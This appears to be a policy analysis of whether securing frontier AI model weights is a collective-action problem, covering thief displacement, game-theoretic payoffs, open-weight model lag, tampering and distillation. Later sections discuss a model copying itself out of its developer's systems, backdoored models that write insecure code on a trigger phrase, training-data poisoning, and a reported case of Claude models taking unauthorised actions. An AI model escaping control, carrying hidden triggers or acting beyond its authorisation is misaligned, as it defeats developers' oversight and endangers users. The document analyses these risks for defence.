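Payment card fraud shows that displacement also depends on the state of the other targets. Chips made cards harder to counterfeit, so criminals in many countries moved to online and other remote payments, where nobody checks the physical card. Fumiko Hayashi, a payments specialist at the Kansas City Fed, found no such surge for debit cards in the United States, which began switching to chips in 2015. Remote fraud on the largest networks rose from 14.3 to 16.9 cents per $100 in the two years before the switch, and by less than 2 cents in the two years after.

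Hayashi suggests two reasons. American criminals could still use the magnetic stripe in shops, so they had less need to move to remote fraud. They also had less to gain from it, because by 2015 American banks and merchants already had fairly good tools against it. The second reason supports Google's call for common security levels, because thieves have little reason to switch targets if the alternative is just as hard. Australia and France, where remote fraud had been a bigger problem, later reduced it by strengthening the checks on remote payments.

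Evidence from computer crime mostly concerns attackers and the services they buy, rather than how they choose victims. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines police action against websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's computers with traffic until they stop working. Police seized 49 web addresses in December 2022. More than half of the sites returned under new addresses, typically within a day, but with 80% to 90% fewer visitors. The first round of seizures cut attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, for about six weeks at most. Customers had moved to competing sites after earlier seizures.

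*The Deterrent and Displacement Effects of Information Security Enforcement* (2008) reports a shift between countries, with attacks from elsewhere increasing substantially after American enforcement against hackers. Neither case closely matches weight theft, but both suggest that online activity can move quickly when it has somewhere else to go.

The evidence makes near-complete displacement plausible for a state that wants a research model and has several similar ones to choose from. For criminals and opportunists, partial displacement seems more likely, and some would probably give up.

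### Thieves who cannot choose

Some thieves have no choice of target. An employee who decides to sell model weights can sell only their employer's. A spy who spent three years working up to a trusted position at one company can't transfer that access to another. If the company's controls stop either of them, its rivals are in no more danger than before.

The same is true of a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems, which Google notes its security measures also guard against. A model running on Google's computers can't escape from a competitor's, so Google's protection against self-exfiltration reduces the risk whatever its competitors do. Those competitors could still lose control of their own models.

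Outside attackers are also less free to switch targets than the argument assumes. A hacker may have found a flaw in one company's software or have a contact at one office. A state may prefer a model that suits the chips and software it already has. A rival company may want to know what a particular competitor is doing. Each of these is a reason to try harder against the original target, or to give up if the attempt fails.

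Suppose each of the five developers has a 5% yearly chance of losing its weights to an insider or to its own model, and one outside attacker makes a single attempt on the easiest target, with a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one developer loses its weights is then 38.1%. If one developer cuts its internal risk to 0.5% and becomes a harder target for outsiders, the outside attacker tries another developer instead. The total risk still falls to 35.2%, a modest gain that doesn't depend on anyone else's security.

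### What a second theft adds

The premise that the first theft does most of the harm is strongest if the thief publishes the weights, because stealing a similar model from another developer then adds almost no harm. Selling the weights widely would have nearly the same effect.

The thieves with the most to gain have good reasons to keep the weights to themselves. A state that steals a research model to get ahead of its rivals would lose much of its advantage by sharing it. A second theft would then give a similar model to another actor, with different aims and perhaps less caution. If each thief independently had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, two thieves would bring the risk to 19% and three to about 27%, so the second theft would be almost as bad as the first. It could be worse if the first thief was a gang with few computers and the second was a government with large data centres.

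One developer's security upgrade removes a larger share of the expected harm if thefts after the first also do harm. In the example with independent attacks, an average of one developer a year loses its weights, and one upgrade lowers that average to 0.82. This removes 18% of the expected harm if every theft does the same amount of harm, compared with 11% if only the first theft does harm. The upgrade also lowers the chance that two or more developers lose their weights in the same year from 26.3% to 18.9%.

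The benefit of joining also no longer grows as others join, because each developer that upgrades prevents an average of 0.18 thefts a year, whether it upgrades first or last. Independent attacks produce a weakest-link pattern only to the extent that the first theft matters more than later ones. But if an attacker always picks the easiest target, one developer upgrading alone prevents no thefts, regardless of how much harm each theft does.

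Developers replace their models often, and a thief with last year's weights will usually want this year's, so later thefts can still do a lot of damage. But a thief who can use a stolen model to automate AI research and develop its successors might never need to steal again. The first theft therefore matters most at the research automation level, which is also where Google insists most firmly on adoption by the whole field.

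## Whether developers free-ride or wait for one another

Google DeepMind calls weight security a collective-action problem but doesn't explain why a developer would hold back from securing its weights. A developer might do so because it benefits from its rivals' security without paying for its own, is waiting to see what they do, worries that they will overtake it, or lacks the means to build the protection. These reasons look much the same from outside but need different remedies.

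### Four reasons to hold back

The economist Mancur Olson made free-riding central to the study of groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a union wins higher pay for a whole factory, a worker who never paid dues gets the raise too, so each worker has a reason to let the others pay. Olson argued that large groups therefore need compulsion, or a separate reward for contributors only. An AI developer free-rides if it benefits from its rivals' security while leaving its own weights poorly protected. A free-riding developer would do this even if it knew that every rival was paying for strong security.

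In an assurance problem, a developer would pay for strong security if it were sure the others would too. Two people moving a piano are in this position, because neither will try to lift it alone but each has no reason to let go while the other is lifting.

A developer that fears falling behind in research might refuse SL4 because the restrictions would slow its researchers while a rival's researchers worked at full speed. It could have this fear even if it didn't care whether the rival's weights were safe.

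Some developers may also be unable to reach a given security level. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, thinks SL5 isn't currently possible. If he is right, free-riding isn't why developers lack SL5, and no fine or promise can produce it until the engineering exists.

### Two developers and one decision

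Suppose two developers have similar models, and strong security costs each of them 4 but brings any developer that pays for it a private benefit of 1, perhaps by protecting trade secrets. If both secure their weights, each also avoids a loss of 4 from the theft of a powerful model. Each ends up with 4 + 1 − 4 = 1, which is better than the 0 each gets if neither acts.

If only one developer acts, the result depends on how thieves choose their targets. If the two developers face separate attacks, each one's security prevents a part of the loss worth 2 to each of them. A developer that acts alone gets 2 + 1 − 4 = −1, and its rival gets 2 without acting. But if a thief goes to whichever developer has weaker security, one developer's security prevents no loss. Acting alone then gives 1 − 4 = −3, and the rival gets 0.

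The table shows what one developer gets in each case. The last column adds a competitive gain to the assurance problem.

| This developer | Its rival | Free-riding | Assurance | Assurance with a competitive gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secures | Secures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Secures | Holds back | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| Holds back | Secures | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the free-riding column, a developer does better by holding back whatever its rival does. It gets 2 instead of 1 if the rival secures its weights, and 0 instead of −1 if the rival doesn't. Both therefore hold back and get 0, although each would get 1 if both secured their weights. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

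Olson expected small groups to cope better, partly because one member may gain enough from the shared benefit to pay for it alone. If Google valued the loss its own security prevents at 4 instead of 2, it would get 4 + 1 − 4 = 1 by acting alone. It would then pay for security regardless of what its rival did, and the rival could free-ride.

In the assurance column, a developer whose rival secures its weights gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by holding back. If the rival holds back, the developer gets −3 by securing its weights alone and 0 by holding back too. It is therefore stable for both developers to act or for neither to. If a developer thinks its rival will act with probability q, securing its own weights is worth q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−3) on average, or 4q − 3, which is more than 0 only if q is above 75%.

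The requirement is much stricter in a larger group. Suppose there are five developers with the same payoffs, and one unprotected company is enough to spoil the benefit for everybody. Each developer then needs to be more than 75% confident that all four others will act. If the four decide independently, that requires about 93% confidence in each of them.

If Google's recommendations are effective "only" when the entire field applies them, a developer that holds back gets no benefit from its rivals' security and so cannot free-ride on it. This strong version of the claim describes an assurance problem. Free-riding is possible only under a milder version, in which partial adoption does some good.

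Competition can bring the dilemma back. Suppose strong security slows research, and an unprotected developer gains 2 when only its rival slows down, perhaps by winning some of the rival's customers. In the last column, a developer whose rival secures its weights now gets 2 by leaving its own unsecured and only 1 by securing them. Both developers again leave their weights unsecured, although neither gains anything from the other's security. Any competitive gain above 1 has this effect. The slower developer would probably lose customers, which would make acting alone worse than −3.

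### What would change their decisions

Free-riders need a penalty or a payment to adopt strong security. In the free-riding column, a fine of more than 1 for weak security would make strong security the better choice whatever the rival did, and so would a payment of more than 1 for strong security. In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) found that American security rules in industries such as nuclear power and health care use one or the other. Information about rivals wouldn't help, because a free-rider that learns its rival is secure still does better by keeping its own security weak.

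Developers with an assurance problem need only good evidence about one another, not a fine. A press release probably isn't enough, since a company could announce strong security and never build it. An outside inspection would be more convincing. A government could also promise to cover the loss of 3 for any developer that acted alone. Neither developer would then risk anything by acting, and the government would probably never have to pay.

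Developers that fear losing ground to each other need a common timetable. If both introduce the restrictions on the same day, neither gains from the other's slower research. But a developer could agree to the date and then miss it, because not introducing the restrictions still gives it a payoff of 2 when its rival complies. A fine of more than 1 removes that temptation. A developer that expects its rival to cheat would still lose 3 by acting alone, so only a fine of more than 3 would be enough by itself. A fine between 1 and 3 turns the competitive dilemma into an assurance problem, which inspections could solve.

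Dividing the work into stages would also help, because a developer that completed the first stage and saw its rival do nothing could stop before it had lost much. But the first stage would have to start early. In 2024, RAND was already calling for immediate investment, so developers that wait until a model can automate research may start too late.

Cheaper security would help in all three versions. In the free-riding column, a developer that acts alone gains 3, so it would pay for security that cost less than 3. In the assurance column, cutting the cost from 4 to 3 lowers the confidence a developer needs from 75% to 50%.

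Some technical work might make stronger security less burdensome. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a way to move from SL3 towards SL4 by checking a model's outputs, so that secretly extracting the weights would take days or years instead of minutes or hours. If a scheme like this made some restrictions on researchers unnecessary, more developers might adopt SL4 without outside pressure.

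Developers also face the same rivals year after year. Suppose each keeps up its security only as long as the other does. A free-rider gains an extra 1 in the first year but loses 1 in every later year, because the rival stops too. Cooperating is then the better choice if, each year, the chance that the contest continues for another year is above 50%. Each developer must also be able to observe the other's security, which is difficult.

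### Airlines and the risk from other people's bags

The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied a similar problem in airline security. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but a bag transferred from a careless airline may still carry a bomb onto the first airline's plane.

Suppose, to exaggerate the effect, that losing a plane costs an airline 100, its own unscreened bags create a 20% chance of a bomb, and unscreened bags transferred from another airline create a separate 20% chance. If the other airline screens its bags, the first airline can cut its risk from 20% to zero by screening too, which is worth 20. If the other airline doesn't, screening cuts the risk only from 36% to 20%, which is worth 16. Screening is worth less in the second case because a bomb in a transferred bag would sometimes have destroyed the plane anyway.

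If screening costs 18, each airline will pay for it only if it expects the other to pay too. If it costs less than 16, both will screen regardless, and if it costs more than 20, neither will. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, found that when participants are identical, the same two stable outcomes exist for a wide range of costs and risks. Either everyone invests in protection or nobody does. In some situations, the incentive to invest falls almost to zero as the number of unprotected participants grows.

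AI developers are better off than airlines in that a rival's carelessness doesn't take away the private benefit of their security. A careless airline can cause the destruction of a careful airline's plane, but a careless AI developer doesn't expose Google's trade secrets. However, AI developers are worse off in that a bomb goes off only once, while a thief can copy and use a stolen model any number of times.

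In a more general model, also published as *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther looked for the smallest group of participants whose investment would lead all the others to invest. This could happen in the earlier example of five developers facing independent attacks, where successive upgrades cut the chance of any theft by about 7, 9, 11, 14 and 17 percentage points. Suppose an upgrade costs a developer as much as a 10-point cut is worth to it. Nobody would choose to go first or second, but if two developers committed anyway, the third would gain by joining, and then the fourth and fifth would too.

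If Google's strongest claim is right and thieves always target the least secure developer, a few leading companies can't expect to bring in everyone else by setting an example. Four of the five would have to commit before the last had any reason to join.

### The race between AI developers

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, applied the idea of collective action to AI companies. Under an older definition of a collective-action problem, each person does better by not cooperating "regardless of what others do". The paper deliberately loosened this to require only that each does better by not cooperating given what they expect others to do. The change extends the definition from the prisoner's dilemma alone to assurance problems as well.

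Askell and colleagues are mainly concerned about speed. A company that spends less on safety and security can develop its models faster and overtake its rivals, which gives them a reason to make the same cuts. Once all of them have done so, their relative positions are roughly unchanged, but their systems are more dangerous. This argument assumes that being first is valuable. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be, since later companies can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes.

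Drug companies also profit from getting to market quickly, yet they don't usually compete by making their drugs less safe. Askell and colleagues think this is mostly because regulation, lawsuits and customers already penalize companies in established industries for safety failures. Weight theft is harder to deter this way because much of the harm would fall on people who never bought anything from the developer, and it could be far more than the developer could pay for.

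Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely: companies trust one another, gain a lot if all cooperate, lose a lot if none do, lose little by cooperating alone, and gain little by holding out while others cooperate. SL4 probably falls short on the last two, because a company that adopts it alone takes on a heavy burden and gives its rivals a chance to overtake it.

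Progress could also become so fast that developers have few chances to respond to one another. Askell and colleagues note that development would then be more like a game played once, which weakens the incentive to cooperate. Such fast progress is most likely around the research automation level, where a short lead could become a large one before a rival could react.

Some evidence suggests that people inside the companies feel this pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories chose to sign, so they may not be typical of employees at these companies. The statement is also about slowing AI progress in general, though it cites the need for time to develop security measures as one reason to slow down.

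Mitch and colleagues apply the argument to security. They warn that developers may see security as an expensive constraint on speed, and may be less willing to invest in it if they believe their peers aren't. They cite former employees who described a lax approach to safety and security at frontier companies. But they spoke to relatively few current employees, so their account is better evidence of what outsiders and former staff believe than of how companies decide.

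### Security that companies would buy anyway

The two-developer example assumes that security costs a company more than it gets back. This may be true of SL4 but is less likely for SL2 or SL3, since companies in every industry guard their trade secrets, and a frontier model is an unusually expensive one.

Suppose a model cost $500 million to develop, in line with the hundreds of millions given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The company keeps its own copy after a theft, so suppose it loses only a fifth of that value, or $100 million. Security that cuts the yearly chance of theft from 20% to 2% is then worth $18 million a year to the company, enough to pay 45 security staff $400,000 each, before counting any benefit to society. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a purely selfish company might buy a good deal of protection.

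Outside estimates of current security roughly fit this. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a Substack essay, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. Developers don't publish enough to confirm either estimate. Private motives may not be the only explanation, since some developers have publicly promised to protect their weights against criminals and insiders.

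Developers have a weaker private incentive to adopt SL4 because of who the thieves are. If a criminal gang stole the weights, it might sell them to a competitor or post them online, and the company would lose customers. An intelligence service might keep them for military use without taking any customers. The most dangerous theft for society could therefore be one of the less expensive for the company, unless the state passed the model to a competitor.

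Reputation may provide some of the missing incentive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which he asks new recruits who joined because of a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done this. He has an obvious interest in this account, and the approach probably works better for practices that recruits can see than for the details of a security system. But if it works for security at all, it raises the private benefit above 1 and makes the dilemma easier to escape.

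Governments could provide another incentive. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, advises developers to prepare for very tight security because a government may eventually choose one of them as a partner. A company that expected this might pay for SL4 early to be the one chosen.

### How much SL4 would slow research

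The same post describes how security against states would affect a researcher's daily work. The researcher would wait for approval before running some experiments and be unable to run others. Some results couldn't leave the secure system because they might reveal too much about the weights. The researcher would also have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and less access to other teams' findings.

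The author expects limits on using the newest models to become especially damaging once those models are as good as human researchers. The author also thinks safety research may suffer more than other research, because much of it involves experiments on the most powerful models. Society would then bear some of the burden of SL4, even though it is also the main beneficiary.

Neither the post nor RAND quantifies the delay. In their *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) call for "productivity-optimised" security standards, which suggests that they also consider the delay a serious obstacle.

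If SL4 made research 10% slower, a developer would lose about five weeks of progress a year, or ten weeks over two years. Amodei says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that accepted this slowdown alone could lose its lead. The slowdown would have little effect on the ranking if every developer accepted it.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic recently accepted a disadvantage of this kind without waiting for its rivals. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is using the time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic also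 moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on more capable models. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

The announcement is only partly about weight security. Anthropic delayed training, and its researchers could continue most of their work during the six weeks, whereas adopting SL4 would restrict how researchers work for as long as the protection lasted.

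*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect much less effect on progress. Their median estimate is that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though they think this is slightly too low. They point out that Anthropic didn't stop its other research. Their estimate covers only the time gained, not any benefit from better security.

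The commercial cost of the delay may also be small. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence, but investors don't seem to have thought the delay would ruin the company's position. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had reached a natural gap between training runs, in which case it gave up even less, though outsiders can't easily check this.

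Anthropic and OpenAI had both made similar sacrifices earlier in the year, but they did so after incidents. OpenAI said in August that it had paused AI training for two weeks, and it announced new security protocols following a hack involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Anthropic paused some training after its Claude models took unauthorised actions (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. An incident gives a company strong private reasons to act, so these pauses are weaker evidence of what it would do for society's benefit alone.

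Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain as free-riding, since the company took on the burden itself and didn't make the delay depend on anyone else. But the delay was a much smaller step than adopting SL4, which Anthropic hasn't promised to do alone. Williams and Freund report that in February 2026 the company made SL4 a recommendation for the whole industry, arguing that adopting it alone might leave the company behind less responsible developers. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's stronger protections if it could do so at similar cost, a promise that a determined free-rider would have no reason to make.

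Fear of falling behind competitors therefore seems the best explanation for Anthropic's position on SL4, though this conclusion relies heavily on the company's own account. A free-rider would also have good reason to claim this fear, because that sounds better than admitting it would rather let others pay. A common timetable with reliable inspections would help distinguish this fear from free-riding, since a company that was only afraid of falling behind would have much less reason to refuse it.

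## When one developer's security still protects, and when open release defeats it

A thief who can't get one developer's model might steal a less careful rival's, or download one whose developer has made the weights public. The benefit of one developer securing its model alone therefore depends largely on how far that model is ahead of the best one the thief could get elsewhere.

### What a lead is worth to a thief

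Suppose one developer's model is six months ahead of the next best, and a state's own AI programme is nine months behind the leader. The state would gain nine months by stealing the leading model. If the leader's security keeps it out and it steals the second-best model instead, it gains only three. The leader has prevented two-thirds of the gain, even though the rival did not improve its security. If the two models were equally good, the state would lose nothing by switching targets.

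Gaps of this size exist. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang puts the leading American laboratories six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models' hacking ability for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In October 2026 the best open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

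These figures probably understate the value of a theft. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes two gaps. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. Published estimates nearly always measure the backward-looking gap, but a theft saves the thief the forward-looking one. For example, a programme that is nine months behind and advances at half the leader's speed needs eighteen months to reach the leader's present position by itself.

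Two models can also have similar overall scores and still be poor substitutes for each other. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model was 95 days behind the best closed models on a general index, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). But it did much worse in a joint American and British government test of hacking ability, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). A thief who wanted a hacking tool would not have accepted Kimi K3 as a replacement for the American models.

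The same could happen with AI research. If a model does nine-tenths of a research team's work, the people doing the rest limit how fast the work goes. That limit disappears once a model can do all of it. If the leader's model can only just do all the work and its rival's falls just short, a thief who settles for the rival's model loses a great deal, even if the two models' test scores are close.

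### Short leads and patient thieves

One objection is that a developer's lead doesn't last, so an intelligence service can wait. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, compared open and closed models on a set of tests, with the best result of each period scaled to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5, and the open-weight DeepSeek V3, released about seven months later, in December 2024, scored 94.1. A thief who failed to steal GPT-4o could have had a very similar model for free by the end of that year.

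This answer is incomplete, because the leading developer keeps improving its models. If it stays six months ahead, a thief who can only get the second-best model is always six months behind. That gap may also come to matter more. If automated research doubled the pace of progress, models six months apart would differ as much as models a year apart do now.

A bigger problem is that the lead changes hands. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google taking turns in the lead in the autumn of 2026, with major releases from all three in September and October. Suppose three developers each lead for four months of the year and only one has good security. Thieves can then steal the best model from one of the other two for eight months of the year.

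A thief can also break in early and stay hidden until there are weights worth stealing. A developer that wants to protect its lead from theft therefore needs security in place before it gains that lead, when the benefit is hardest to see.

Keeping the best model unreleased lengthens the lead but makes theft more tempting. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, made this point to a US congressional commission about Anthropic's Mythos, which was then unavailable to the public. China couldn't try the model, so it would have to steal it to learn its capabilities. Lohn added that companies with such models hold thousands of newly discovered software flaws, which are themselves worth stealing.

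### Tampering with the weights

Someone who gets into a developer's systems might alter the weights instead of copying them. Google says its security measures are meant to prevent this "unauthorized modification" as well as exfiltration, partly because an intruder could remove a model's safeguards this way.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, divide such attacks into sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model might behave normally until it received a particular phrase, then write insecure code. A more advanced one might serve the attacker all the time, though Banerjee and Aarne think current models can't do this.

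Rivals' carelessness matters much less when the threat is sabotage. If Google keeps a hostile employee from altering its model, its customers are safe from that employee whatever happens at OpenAI. An attacker who wants to put flaws in as much software as possible could alter another company's coding model instead, but would then reach that company's customers, not Google's. A state that wants to slow down the leading developer has no reason to sabotage anyone else. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, treats both sabotage and theft as Chinese motives for attacking American companies' unreleased models. Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely to sabotage models with the capabilities they were writing about, but expect such sabotage to become plausible as AI becomes central to weapons.

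Subversion could be especially harmful in a model that does AI research, because the model would help build its successors and might pass the hidden behaviour on to them. The first developer with such a model therefore has a reason to guard it closely, even if that developer expects every rival to be careless.

Weight security prevents only some of these attacks, however. Requiring two people to approve a change to the weights would stop a lone employee from retraining the model in secret, but it wouldn't stop an outsider from planting harmful text on public websites for the developer to collect as training data. Banerjee and Aarne consider this one of the main routes of attack, and cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). To defend against it, a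 developer has to check its training data and test the finished model. Google's example measures for SL2+ include a review of training data for signs of tampering.

### A model that copies itself out

Google's protection against a model copying itself out of the company doesn't depend on its rivals' security either. RAND's security levels are an imperfect guide to this protection because they rank human attackers. A model that automates research starts inside the company, with legitimate access to code, chips and perhaps its own weights, so it resembles an employee more than an outside intruder. Google has a separate, lower threshold for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that it can't rule out them significantly undermining human control. When a model reaches that threshold, Google assesses the risk from using it internally and may add measures such as monitoring its written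 reasoning.

Some of the protections against spies would still work. Moonshot's latest model has 3 trillion parameters, so its weights would fill three terabytes at one byte per parameter. An AI system trying to send out a copy of that size would need about five weeks at one megabyte per second, the rate used earlier to illustrate SL4.

Security that keeps a model from escaping on its own retains much of its value even if similar weights are already public. A downloaded model more or less does what the person running it asks, whereas an escaped model would be pursuing an aim its developer hadn't approved, and the developer could no longer switch it off.

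### Showing that strong security is workable

One developer's experience could also settle arguments that now hold the others back. RAND's experts disagreed about how much strict limits on outgoing data would disrupt legitimate work. A company that ran its most important model at SL4 for a year would learn the answer, which more expert interviews can't provide.

If the delay turned out to be 3% instead of 10%, rivals would have less to fear from following. If it were 30%, everyone would know that SL4 needed redesigning before anyone made it compulsory. Suppliers would also have a first customer for the special hardware, which should make it cheaper for the next one. But rivals wouldn't learn much unless the developer published its results, and a company that had found a cheap way to secure its weights might prefer to keep it secret.

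### When similar weights are free to download

A developer's security is less reassuring if another developer publishes a comparable model, because a thief can download that model and has no need to steal one. The other developer has released its weights by choice, not through carelessness.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the leading example. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index when Moonshot unveiled it in October 2026. GPT-6 Astra had come out only the month before. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. If that index is a fair guide, a thief who stole GPT-6 Astra after that date would have gained little in general ability.

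Raschka measured the lag as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag was 64 days. It grows daily until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and by 3 December it was 93 days. On that date, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

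Someone who steals a model's weights gains at most that model's lead over the best open-weight model. By Raschka's figures, someone who stole Claude Fable 5.2 on 3 December would have been about three months ahead of someone who downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro for free. If the best open-weight model had been a year behind, the thief's lead would have been about four times as long.

Other measurements give a somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate, listed on its *Open-weight models* page, was about three months. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and put open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions, most likely because some developers tune their models to well-known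 tests. If so, public scores make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Raschka notes that closed developers may also have better models that they haven't released, which would make the true gap even longer.

The gap between closed and open models has also lasted in hacking, but the models anyone can download have improved quickly. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), the British government's AI Security Institute reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. The institute uses the gap to anticipate when an ability will be available without a closed developer's protections.

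Publishing a model also makes it available to criminals who could never have broken into a company at SL2, whereas a state that steals weights will probably keep them to itself. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Licence terms are a weak barrier to misuse. The paper cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes that the licence prohibited.

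Companies have sound commercial reasons to publish their model weights. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines. Advice to protect weights at SL4 is irrelevant to a developer in that position unless it first agrees not to publish them. Google's call for the entire field to apply SL4 to models that automate research therefore seems to imply that nobody should publish the weights of such models, but Google never says so, and its framework allows open release where the benefits outweigh the risks.

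### Whether any open-weight model is near the research thresholds

No public evidence shows that an open-weight model has reached either of Google's research thresholds. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro's general ability roughly matched that of the best closed model of early September. Google had far more computing power and a newer model, yet it reported in October that Gemini 4 Argon had not significantly accelerated its research end to end. The Chinese company MiniMax has said that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training, but this is much less than doing a whole team's work.

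This evidence is indirect because the acceleration threshold depends on how much using the model speeds up a developer's research, and Moonshot hasn't published anything that would let outsiders judge that. A general index may also be a poor guide to research ability, as it was to Kimi K3's hacking ability.

For now, open release removes much of the benefit of securing ordinary frontier models, but it has not yet affected the models covered by Google's strictest recommendation. If a closed model reached the automation level and open models still lagged by three to seven months, strong security would keep the ability from thieves for about that long, until somebody published an equivalent.

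Open models could take longer to catch up with a secured model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that companies often change their minds about publishing. Meta, once the most prominent advocate of open models, had been backing away, and Alibaba had been leaning towards closed releases. A company with a model that could do its researchers' work would also have a new commercial reason to keep it private. Developers with the most computing power could run the most copies of such a model on their own research, which might extend a lead of a few months.

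### Learning from a model's answers

Through distillation, a competitor can also gain some of a model's ability without access to its weights. The competitor can train its own model on the stronger model's answers, and can also use the stronger model to clean training data or grade the weaker model's attempts at difficult problems.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), collects what American developers have disclosed. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which an outside researcher estimated at 150 to 400 billion tokens. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

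Weight security does not prevent this kind of copying, because the customer never needs the weights file. A developer has to rely on other defences, such as checking who its customers are, spotting suspicious patterns of questions, and hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning. A developer could reach SL5 and still have its model's abilities copied through its ordinary paid service.

It is uncertain how much a developer loses to distillation, in which others train a model on its model's answers. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation lets a developer reach similar broad ability with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. In one experiment, DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Student models trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Long chains of reasoning are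 also hard to acquire by imitation alone, so a developer that uses distillation still has to let its model learn by trial and error, which also takes computing power.

佘 argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro disproves the idea that Chinese models depend on distillation, because it improved after American companies had tightened their defences. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, and Moonshot could have gathered useful answers before then. CNAS concedes that no outsider can properly measure distillation's effect, since that would mean training the same model with and without the distilled data.

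People also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. CEPA, another Washington think tank, describes a letter from technology companies opposing a ban on open weights. The companies write that every major laboratory uses distillation and that policymakers shouldn't confuse it with unlawful misappropriation. OpenAI signed the letter a few days after the others.

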